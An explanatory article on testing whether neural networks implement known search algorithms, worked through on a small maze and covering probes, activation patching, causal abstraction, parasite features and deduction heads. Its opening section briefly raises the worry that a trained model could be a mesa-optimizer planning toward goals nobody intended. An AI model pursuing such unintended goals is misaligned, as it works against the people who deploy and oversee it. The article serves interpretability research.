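# Matching the internals of neural networks to known search algorithms

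## Search algorithms and the intermediate states that tell them apart

A search algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for finding a route from a starting point to a goal, such as a path through a maze, a chain of links in a graph or a series of moves in a game. People design these procedures by hand, and for many of them they can prove what the procedure will find and how much memory it needs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward. Some networks learn in this way to solve mazes, graph problems, chess positions and levels of Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares), although nobody gave them a search procedure. Researchers compare the computation inside these networks with a procedure they already know, called the reference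 algorithm.

A network that really searches may handle problems unlike those in its training data, and knowing which search algorithm it runs helps predict where it will fail. Some researchers also worry about mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves run an optimization process, because such a model could be good at finding plans for a goal nobody intended it to have.

The comparison depends on intermediate states, which are what an algorithm holds in memory between its steps. A small maze is enough to show how much these states can differ between algorithms.

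### One maze, four searches

The maze has six junctions, S, A, B, C, D and G, and five corridors: S-A, A-C, S-B, B-D and D-G. The start is S and the goal is G. Pulled straight, the whole thing is a single line with the start in the middle:

C – A – S – B – D – G

In graph terms, the junctions are vertices and the corridors are edges. The only route from S to G that doesn't double back is S-B-D-G, which is three corridors long.

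**Breadth-first search** works outward from the start. It keeps a frontier of vertices that it has reached but not yet expanded, and it expands a vertex by looking up its neighbours and adding the new ones to the frontier. On the maze, the frontier is {S}, then {A, B}, then {C, D}, then {G}, where the search stops. *Uninformed Search Strategies*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook, describes the usual program, which keeps the frontier as a queue and always takes the entry that has waited longest. If the program expands one vertex at a time, the queue holds S; then A, B; then B, C; then C, D; then D; then G. This is the same search with two intermediate states added. A network that processes many vertices in parallel could skip those states and move a whole frontier per step, so a researcher has to allow for both versions.

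The search also has to store how it reached each junction, or it could find that G is reachable without being able to recover the route. The textbook's version does this by keeping whole paths in the queue. The junctions found so far form the reachable set, which is {S, A, B} within one corridor of the start and {S, A, B, C, D} within two.

**Depth-first search** differs from breadth-first search only in taking the newest entry instead of the oldest, which makes the frontier a stack. If it tries neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes from S to A to C, finds nothing new, backs up to S, and then goes to B, D and G. The stack holds S; then A, B; then C, B; then B; then D; then G. After two expansions, both searches have B and C waiting and differ only in which they take next. Someone who could read the set of waiting junctions out of a network, but not their order, could not tell the two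 searches apart at that moment.

Depth-first and breadth-first search differ greatly in how much they store. For a graph with three branches at every vertex and a path ten edges deep, artint.info's formulas imply that depth-first search stores at most 20 paths besides the current one, while breadth-first search stores at least 3⁹, or 19,683. This difference hardly matters on a small maze, where a network can give each junction its own slot. The number of sequential steps is the tighter limit there. Breadth-first search needs three rounds to reach G if it expands a whole frontier at once, while depth-first search needs five forward moves plus backtracking.

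**Value iteration** has no frontier. It stores a number for every state, the state's value, which says how good it is to be there. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* gives the update rule:

vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ vₖ(s′)]

Here s is a state, a an action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the sum runs over all pairs of s′ and r. The term p is the transition model: it gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to s′ and pays r. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. In the maze every action has one certain outcome and every step costs 1, so with γ = 1 the rule becomes much simpler:

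vₖ₊₁(s) = max over neighbours s′ of [−1 + vₖ(s′)]

G keeps the value 0 throughout, and every other junction starts at minus infinity, meaning that no route to the goal is known yet. The first sweep, which updates every junction once, gives D the value −1. The second gives B −2, the third gives S −3, the fourth gives A −4 and the fifth gives C −5. From any junction, moving repeatedly to the neighbour with the highest value then leads to the goal. The correct move from S can be found after two sweeps, when B has a finite value and A is still at minus infinity. A network that needs only the next move from S could therefore stop with half of the junctions still at minus infinity.

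The intermediate values depend on the starting values, and the chapter allows any starting values as long as the goal has 0. If all the junctions start at 0, every junction except G has the value −1 after one sweep, and every junction except G and D has −2 after two. The final table is still the same, and each junction reaches its final value at the same sweep as before, D at the first, B at the second and S at the third. The pattern to look for in a network is therefore correct values spreading out from the goal, one corridor per sweep.

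Even that holds only if every update in a sweep reads the old table. The chapter's own program overwrites a single table as it goes, and it would finish the maze in one sweep if it visited the junctions in the order D, B, S, A, C. The variant in artint.info's *Decision Processes* drops sweeps and updates one state at a time. It can store just the values, but then needs an extra calculation to find the best action. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) splits the update into two steps, first computing a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state and then a value V(s), the highest of those scores. At S, once the table has settled, the score is −5 for going to A and −3 for going to B. A network might hold the scores, the values or both.

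**Dead-end filling** repeatedly closes any junction that has only one open corridor, except the start and the goal. It closes C first, which makes A a dead end, then closes A, leaving the path S-B-D-G. It stores only whether each junction is open or closed, and it doesn't use distance or direction. It needs no transition model beyond the map, but it is guaranteed to leave a single path only in a maze without loops, because a loop has no dead end to start from.

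Side by side, with value iteration started from minus infinity, the four runs look like this:

| Step | Breadth-first: frontier | Depth-first: new junction | Value iteration: new value | Dead-end filling: closed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | G = 0 | none |
| 1 | A, B | A | D = −1 | C |
| 2 | C, D | C | B = −2 | C, A |
| 3 | G | B, after backing up | S = −3 | finished |
| 4 | finished | D | A = −4 | |
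| 5 | | G | C = −5 | |

### What the answers alone can settle

All four procedures return S-B-D-G, but so would any correct solver, since the maze has no other route. Adding a sixth corridor, between C and D, creates a loop that makes their results differ. Depth-first search, still trying neighbours in alphabetical order, returns S-A-C-D-G, which is one corridor too long. Dead-end filling finds nothing to fill. Breadth-first search and value iteration both return S-B-D-G. Outputs can therefore rule out some candidates, so it makes sense to compare them before examining a network's internals.

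But outputs can't always tell search algorithms apart. Breadth-first search and value iteration both find the shortest route, so they give the same answer on every maze where that route is unique. Iterative deepening is even harder to tell from breadth-first search by its answers. It runs a depth-first search with a limit of one edge, discards the work, starts again with a limit of two, and so on. According to artint.info, it explores the paths to goal nodes in the same order as breadth-first search. But it rebuilds those paths each time instead of storing them, so the two algorithms have very different memory contents. Memory also separates breadth-first search (A and B marked) from value iteration (D marked) after a single step.

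Different algorithms can pass through matching states on a particular input, so examining a network's internals can also mislead. The next algorithm is an example.

### The other reference algorithms

**Dijkstra's algorithm** is for graphs whose edges have different costs. It orders the frontier by the cost of getting from the start to each vertex and expands the vertex with the lowest cost first. Artint.info describes a version called lowest-cost-first search. A network running the algorithm would have to store the cost so far for each frontier vertex and find the minimum before each expansion. Suppose the corridor S-B in the original maze costs 3 and the others cost 1. Dijkstra's algorithm then expands S, A, C, B, D, G, at costs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Depth-first search expands them in the same order, and the waiting junctions also match at every step, so only the stored costs distinguish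 the two algorithms on this input. A researcher who tested only this maze and looked only at the order of expansion could easily report the wrong algorithm.

**A\*** (pronounced "A star") always expands the path with the lowest score. artint.info's *Informed (Heuristic) Search* defines the score of a path p as f(p) = cost(p) + h(p), where cost(p) is the cost so far and h(p) estimates the remaining cost from the end of p to the goal. If h never overestimates, the number of branches at each node is bounded, and all edge costs are above some positive constant, the first path A* returns has the lowest possible cost. If each corridor again has cost 1 and h is exact, B scores 1 + 2 = 3 and A scores 1 + 4 = 5, so the search expands S, B, D and G. A remains on the frontier, and C is never added to it. If h is 0 everywhere, A* is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm.

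Whether a network matches A* depends mostly on when it estimates distances to the goal. The estimate for a junction has to be available when that junction joins the frontier, before the search has explored anything beyond it. Estimates that appear only after the route is complete would be poor evidence for A*.

**Bellman-Ford** also handles costs, but it doesn't pick a cheapest vertex. It stores a distance for every vertex, starting with 0 for the start and infinity for the rest. In each round it goes through all the edges, and if the distance to u plus the cost of the edge from u to v is less than the distance stored for v, it stores the sum as v's new distance. On the maze, A and B get 1, then C and D get 2, then G gets 3. The junctions whose numbers change in each round are the frontiers of breadth-first search. Run from G instead of S, it gives D 1, B 2 and S 3, which is the value iteration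 table without the minus signs. When outcomes are certain, γ is 1, and updates happen in full rounds, value iteration and Bellman-Ford from the goal are the same computation, so a network that matches one also matches the other.

**Backward chaining** starts at the goal and looks for the start. artint.info's *Direction of Search* describes it as a search in the inverse graph, where all the edges are reversed. On the maze it visits G, D, B, S and never reaches A or C. It never has to choose between vertices, and the same holds in any tree whose edges point away from the start, because each vertex has only one parent. On such a tree, a network would need to store only the current vertex and the path so far. On graphs where a vertex can have several parents, backward chaining needs a frontier like any other search.

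**Bidirectional search** works forward from the start S and backward from the goal G. The forward frontier goes from {S} to {A, B} while the backward one goes from {G} to {D}. One more forward step reaches D, which joins S-B-D to D-G. A network would have to keep the two frontiers separate, test at each step whether they share a vertex, and then join the two halves of the path. artint.info's *More Sophisticated Search* notes that two depth-first searches are likely to miss each other, whereas two breadth-first searches are sure to meet. Searching from both ends is faster because, with b branches per vertex and a route of k edges, one search covers on the order of bᵏ paths, while two searches of half the depth cover about 2bᵏᐟ².

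**Monte Carlo tree search** builds a tree of possible futures by making many passes from the current position, rather than working through the graph in a fixed order or filling in a complete table. Each pass follows promising or little-tried moves down the tree, adds a new position at the bottom, estimates its value, and carries the estimate back up to the moves that led there. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses this search. One output of Leela's network proposes moves to explore, and another predicts the result of the game. Moves with a stronger proposal or a better predicted result get more visits, and the engine plays the most-visited move.

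In Leela, an ordinary program runs this tree search and calls the network from outside. A network that did the same search internally would have to store a growing tree, with a visit count and an average result for each move, and repeatedly return to the top of it. That is a lot to fit into one pass through a network, and showing that a network does it would require evidence for each of these parts.

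### Where a network could keep such things

A network computes in **layers**, each of which transforms a list of numbers with its fixed weights and passes the result to the next. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The **hidden state** is the set of activations that a network carries from one layer or time step to the next. While the network runs, a frontier or a table of values could be stored only in the hidden state.

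Many of these networks are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and keep a hidden state for each one. A token may be a word, the name of a vertex or, in Leela's case, a square of the chessboard. **Attention** is the operation that moves information between tokens. Each token assigns weights to the others and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. For example, the token for B could receive the information that a corridor leads from B to D.

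A **recurrent network** uses the same weights repeatedly to update a hidden state. Value iteration works in much the same way. Lee and colleagues show that a network built to imitate value iteration on a grid is a recurrent network whose state is one number per cell. A network's architecture limits which algorithms it can run. A network with two layers that can each do one sweep can't compute the value of S, because the goal is three corridors away, but a recurrent network can apply its weights again to do another sweep.

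To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a **linear probe**, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from the activations. For the maze, one would record the hidden state on thousands of mazes, label each recording with whether B is on the frontier at that step of a breadth-first search, and test whether the probe predicts the label correctly on mazes left out of its training. For chess, Sandmann and colleagues use bilinear probes, which score two squares together, because a move has a starting square and a destination square.

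A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. It may also use the information and still output something else. In some chess positions, Sandmann and colleagues found the winning move in Leela's middle layers but a different move in its final output.

**Activation patching** tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher replaces some activations with those from another input and measures how the output changes. In the chess work, the other input is a slightly altered board, for example with a piece added or removed. The researchers copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original board, then measure how much the odds of the correct move change.

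Patching could distinguish value iteration from breadth-first search on the maze, even though the two always give the same answer. An experimenter would run the network on a second maze, identical except that the goal is at C, and copy the activations for A and B into a run on the original maze, just before the network computes its route. If the network does value iteration, the patch gives A a value of −1 and B a value of −3, so the first move from S should change from B to A. If it does breadth-first search, it records the same thing for A and B in both mazes ("reached from S in one step"), so the patch should change nothing. Interchange interventions formally test such predictions by making the same swap in the network and in the reference algorithm and checking that the two still agree.

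## Testing whether a network implements a given algorithm

Correct answers are the weakest evidence that a network runs a particular search algorithm, and the easiest to get. Errors that match the algorithm's own are stronger evidence, as are intermediate states of the algorithm that a probe can find inside the network. Changing one of those states and seeing the answer change as the algorithm implies is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be an account of which weights carry out which step.

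### What each kind of evidence leaves open

A network's correct answers rule out only the algorithms that would have answered differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1 to 10 in order, while two look for duplicates by counting. They hand-coded each procedure as a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same procedure inside. All 600 networks had an accuracy of at least 96%, so no one could have told from accuracy which of them sorted and which counted.

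Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers because there are many ways to be wrong. A network that took the same detours as depth-first search on hundreds of mazes with loops would be very unlikely to be running breadth-first search. Researchers have made such comparisons on maze-solving networks. But different algorithms can fail in the same places. Value iteration stopped after three sweeps and breadth-first search stopped after three rounds will both wrongly report that goals more than three corridors away are unreachable. A network with the same failures has probably run out of steps, which could happen with almost any of the candidate algorithms.

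A probe tests for the intermediate states themselves, but it can detect the wrong quantity. On the route S-B-D-G, the distance from the start and the distance to the goal always add up to three. A probe trained on such routes to report the distance to the goal could be right every time on a network that stores only the distance from the start. The training mazes need dead ends and routes of many lengths so that one distance does not determine the other. Even when a probe detects the right quantity, the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. The same doubt applies when researchers read a quantity directly off one channel, as they have done in a network that plays Sokoban.

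Researchers can test whether a network uses particular activations by changing them and observing the output. If they raise the value stored for location A and the network then moves to A, it was responding to something in those activations. However, a different algorithm might predict the same result, and the change might have reached the output along a path that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

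An account of the weights could settle both. It would show how −2 at B becomes −3 at S, and it would cover mazes that nobody has run, but it is hard to produce. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every low-level fact about a network, including every weight, and still don't understand it. They want a description at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the individual weights and the table of inputs and outputs. Someone has to propose that description and then show that it is correct, not just plausible.

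### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a precise version of the test by intervention. The algorithm must first be written as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged. For value iteration on the maze, the variables are the table entries Vₖ(s), one for each junction s and sweep k, and the rule is the update rule. The output is the first move from S, which goes to the neighbour with the highest value in the last table.

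Geiger and colleagues introduce the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. If the experimenter changes the intermediate sum to its value on the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then makes the matching change in the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold the sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also returns 12, it passes the test for this pair of inputs.

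This double swap is called an interchange intervention. The input that receives the value is called the base, and the input that supplies it is called the source. If the network and the algorithm agree for every base, source and intermediate variable, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm can be far simpler than the network because it can leave out most of the connections between neurons.

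The 2021 paper also applied the method to a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain many words like "every" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and a recurrent network got 46%. The interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that had produced the correct answers, but revealed no such structure in the recurrent network.

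**The alignment map** specifies which parts of the network correspond to which variables. The simplest map assigns whole neurons to each variable, but networks often spread a quantity over several neurons. Suppose that A has two activations, p and q, and that the network stores A's value as p + q and A's distance from the start as q − p. In one maze, the value is −4 and the distance is 1, so p = −2.5 and q = −1.5. In another, the value is −1 and the distance is again 1, so p = −1 and q = 0. Copying only p or only q from the second maze into the first gives p + q = −2.5 instead of the intended −1, even though the network does store a value for A. An experimenter who first rotates the axes by 45 degrees can swap the value without changing the distance.

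In general, the map is a reversible function φ that turns the hidden state into a new list of numbers. The experimenter applies φ to the base and source states, copies the numbers that belong to the chosen variable from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into a hidden state. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ by gradient descent until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

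**Interchange intervention accuracy**, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; X ← s) = A(b; X ← s)]

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s) of base and source inputs in a test set D. N(b; X ← s) is the network's answer on b after swapping in the value of variable X from s, and A(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means they agreed on every pair. Researchers normally measure IIA on pairs they didn't use to train φ.

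### The swap on the six-junction maze

The earlier patching experiment on the maze becomes an interchange intervention if the experimenter swaps only one variable, the value of A. The first maze, the base, is the original one. In the second, the source, C and G trade places, so that G adjoins A:

G – A – S – B – D – C

After five sweeps of value iteration, A has the value −4 in the first maze and −1 in the second. The experimenter replaces the −4 with the −1 in the first maze, where B has the value −2. A now has a higher value than B, so the first move from S changes from B to A. This is a bad move, because A leads only to C in the first maze. A network that runs value iteration should therefore make this mistake after the same replacement, but not without it.

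Forward breadth-first search holds no value for A that depends on the goal, so its first move should still be B. Other reference algorithms have their own implications:

| Algorithm | Held for A, first maze | Held for A, second maze | First move after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | −4 | −1 | A |
| Breadth-first search from G, with step counts | not reached | 1 step from G | A |
| Breadth-first search from S | 1 step from S | 1 step from S | B |
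| Dead-end filling | closed | open | unsettled, as A and B are both open |

The swap distinguishes value iteration from forward search, but not from a backward search that counts its steps, because the step counts are value iteration's values without the minus signs.

The effect of the swap depends on when it happens. If the experimenter inserts −1 for A one sweep earlier, in the fourth table, the fifth sweep recalculates A from its neighbours and gets −4 again, so the first move is still B. A network that switched to A in both cases would not match value iteration with five full sweeps and a move chosen from the last table. A causal model with a separate variable for each sweep is therefore easier to refute than one with a single variable for "the value of A".

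The alignment map also has to pick out the value without including information about the maze's layout. In the second maze, the activations for A may include the fact that one of A's corridors leads to the goal. Copying everything stored at A could give this fact to a forward search that is still running, which would then find G through A and switch its move too.

A network can have a fairly high IIA for an algorithm it isn't running. Suppose the network runs forward breadth-first search and is tested on all four pairs in which each of the two mazes serves as base and as source. When base and source are the same maze, the swap changes nothing, and the network agrees with value iteration because both are right. When they differ, value iteration would choose A in the first maze and B in the second, where the inserted −4 is worse than B's −3. The network still makes the correct moves, so it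 disagrees both times, and its IIA for value iteration is 50%. The figure would be much higher on a test set in which most swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

Even a perfect IIA may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this on networks small enough that their possible explanations can be listed. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in different ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and these have different intermediate values.

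One study of a network that computes XOR first took two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons that might hold their intermediate values. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of exactly 1, including some for each algorithm. It then worked from the network towards the algorithm by searching for circuits, which are subnetworks that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. It found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

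Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

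It isn't clear how much of this carries over to search. The XOR task has only four inputs, apart from added noise, and its intermediate values are single bits, so an algorithm can easily match by chance. A candidate algorithm for a maze network has to match many numbers on many mazes. Some of the extra matches are also harmless. Many of the 159 mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, and few people would mind if a network fitted both value iteration and Bellman-Ford from the goal. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed perfectly. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would, and this seems fair.

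### Alignment maps that supply the algorithm themselves

The alignment map is a second source of trouble, because a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem about maps that may be any reversible function, including non-linear ones. With such maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps whose values come from real inputs, provided that five assumptions hold:

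- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and for digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
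- The network solves the task.

The maze example shows why this can happen. If the hidden state identifies the whole maze, φ can itself run value iteration to calculate the move after the swap, and its inverse can return a hidden state that makes the rest of the network output that move. The IIA for value iteration would then be perfect even if the network were running breadth-first search or had memorised the answers.

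The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and such a map might have been impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, so they tested this by training maps of increasing complexity. In one task, the network receives two pairs of vectors and has to decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA was markedly lower in the third layer of the trained network, which suggested that the equality judgements were hard to find there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

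They then tried networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover because its last assumption fails. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on the same task. The results were starker with language models from the Pythia family, which had to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second name is the one repeated later. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. With untrained models, the alignment was perfect. A model with random weights has no method for finding Juana, so the method must have come from the map.

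Learned maps did not fit every candidate algorithm. In the task with four vectors, one candidate copies the first vector and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, so a larger map might have succeeded.

Researchers testing whether a network implements an algorithm face the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, they may miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which non-linear maps to allow.

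### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can connect two unrelated parts of a network. Its theorem concerns two directions in the hidden state, where a direction is a fixed weighted sum of activations. The discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. The steering direction changes the output when an experimenter pushes the hidden state along it. A parasite feature results when the alignment map links the two directions into a single variable even though the network doesn't use the first to control the second.

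The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an ordinary English language model gains one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An alignment map can use a direction halfway between the two. Copying the value along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

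The theorem states when an invertible linear map can do this. Both directions have to exist and must not be parallel, and the inputs have to be well enough separated. The last condition comes from two demands on the swap. A swap pushes the hidden state along the steering direction by c times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, where c is the amplification that the map applies. If the two inputs are of different kinds, they differ by more than 2d, where d is the margin on each side of the dividing line. That push has to be enough to change the output, and the distance to cover is at most m + t, where m is the furthest that any input lies along the steering direction and t is the point beyond which the output is certain to change. If the inputs are of the same kind, they differ by at most w, and the push must be smaller than g, the smallest distance from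 any input to the steering threshold. A suitable c therefore has to satisfy

2dc > m + t and wc < g,

and there is one whenever g/w > (m + t)/2d. Tight clusters make w small, which makes this easier to meet. Sutter and colleagues expect many pairs of properties and outputs to meet it at some layer of a real model. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

They also found parasite features in practice. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, they trained a map to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and the swaps had a strong effect. The map was only a little more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the whole hidden state and then applied a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. Nobody believes the model has such a rule, so this result alone misleads no one.

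The second case is more worrying because researchers had proposed the feature. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable that says whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found something that worked as a carry variable under swaps.

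Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use it. Sutter and colleagues moved the hidden state across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the model's answer at each point. The two kinds of addition problem separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the answer changed along the other. By contrast, the model does use the subject's number to choose the verb's number, and in that case the inputs lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Deleting the plane from the hidden state lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points, so the plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can evidently add without it. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

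Researchers disagree about whether such cases are always misleading. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works through a direction that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also overlap with directions that don't affect the output, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that a result is misleading. Sutter and colleagues base their argument on the lack of any causal relation between the two directions, which is hard to define exactly in a network where everything connects to everything. They offer conditions that should usually be enough to show that no such relation exists, but don't claim a full definition.

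A maze network could also produce a parasite. Suppose a network runs breadth-first search from S and has one direction that records which side of S the goal is on, and another that pushes the first move towards A. A map that links these two directions would pass the test with the −1. One way to detect the parasite is to take the value for A from a third maze, where the goal is on A's side but three corridors beyond A. Value iteration would give A a value of −3, which is worse than B's −2, so the first move should still be to B. The linked directions would push it towards A instead. This check wouldn't catch a parasite that also tracked distance.

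### What can restore the claim

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not have to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control the network. Someone who only wants to know when a maze-solving network will fail could accept two algorithms that imply the same failures. They could then claim only that value iteration is a useful model of the network, not that the network runs value iteration, but this weaker claim is sometimes enough.

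Restricting the alignment map preserves more of the original claim. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested, complex non-linear maps were near-perfect throughout training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the test measures something about the model. The researchers are nevertheless cautious about this result, because they could not justify the intuition formally and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Using a linear map also assumes that the network stores the algorithm's values linearly. Other researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and a linear map might miss a search algorithm whose values had a shape like that. Maze networks allow a further restriction that assumes less. An experimenter can require A's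 value to be stored in the activations for A and use the same map for every junction, which makes it much harder for the map itself to contain the algorithm.

Testing on held-out interventions helps if they differ enough from the training swaps. A random split is too easy, since the non-linear maps in the 2025 experiments did well on held-out sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test set was low. For mazes, the equivalent would be to test on layouts, sizes and values that were absent from training. Memorisation would then be a poor explanation of a high score, but the test would also reject some maps that are correct over a narrower range. It would do little to rule out parasite features, which also passed on held-out data because the two directions they link exist for new inputs too.

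Comparing rival algorithms takes more than a single IIA. The experimenter scores value iteration, forward search and dead-end filling with the same kind of map and the same number of training examples, on swaps where their answers differ. An untrained network and an absurd algorithm, such as the rule that women take plural verbs, are useful controls. If either gets a high score, a high score for value iteration isn't informative. The comparison covers only the rivals that somebody thought of, and it can't distinguish algorithms with the same intermediate states.

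Sun and Toneva's measure, congruity, compares two networks without requiring anyone to identify the algorithm in either. It uses the hidden states of both networks and of variants of each, made by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. Congruity is high if a network's hidden states resemble those of the other network as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. Among the 600 networks with known procedures, it averaged 0.43 between different ways of sorting and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A similar comparison could place a trained maze network beside networks built to run breadth-first search and value iteration. But congruity relies on linear similarity between hidden states, and a hand-built network may store the same values quite differently from a trained one. Sun and Toneva regard a successful alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient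 for claiming that a network implements it.

With a restricted map, unfamiliar mazes and several rival algorithms, a researcher can fairly claim that the network responds to changes in its hidden state as value iteration would and the rivals would not. Whether the network uses the supposed values when nobody interferes is a separate claim, and the easiest way to check it is to delete them. If the network still solves the maze, either it has a backup or it never needed the values, as seems to have been the case with the carry variable.

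A weight-level account goes further by tracing the connection that a parasite lacks. For value iteration, it would have to show which weights write a value at B, which weights bring it to S, and how the network compares it with the value at A. In the thought experiment with the gender neuron, checking the outgoing weights would settle the question. Such an account also needs no trained alignment map, so the algorithm cannot come from the map. It supports the claim most fully, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network. Even complete access to the weights does not determine how to interpret them, because each XOR circuit has hundreds of possible labellings. The researcher still has to derive new predictions from the interpretation and test them.

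## Transformers that follow edges one step at a time

Attention is good at lookups, such as finding a vertex's parent in a list of edges, so a transformer can trace a whole path by repeating this lookup in successive layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a small network that does this. The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head (an attention operation with its own weights).

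The network finds paths in binary trees with 16 vertices. Each vertex has at most two children, and every vertex except the root has exactly one parent. The input lists the edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal and the root. The goal is a leaf, a vertex without children. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one vertex at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

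The task is hard because the network must write the path from the root to the goal. If the root has two children, the network has to determine which one leads to the goal before it can write anything, and it has only one pass through six layers to do so.

### How the network climbs

The six-junction maze becomes a tree of this kind if every corridor points away from S: S→A, A→C, S→B, B→D and D→G. With G as the goal, the computation runs as follows:

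1. In layer 1, the position of each child in the edge list takes in its parent, so the G in D→G now also holds D. The last position in the input, where the network will produce its answer, takes in the goal, G.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge whose child is G and copies its parent, D.
3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge whose child is D and copies B.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge whose child is B and copies S, the root.

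The last position now holds the whole route, and the network can answer B. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this **deduction heads**. They resemble induction heads, which other researchers had found in language models. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves what came after it, whereas a deduction head retrieves what came before it. The network uses layer 1 for preparation, so its six layers can climb at most five edges.

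This is backward chaining, which needs no frontier in a tree because each vertex has only one parent. Having a single parent suits attention, because a head returns a blend of everything it matches. If G had two parents, the head would retrieve both at once, and the network would have to keep two paths separate. Searching forward from S would cause this problem immediately, since S has two children. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the network could have learned to keep a frontier.

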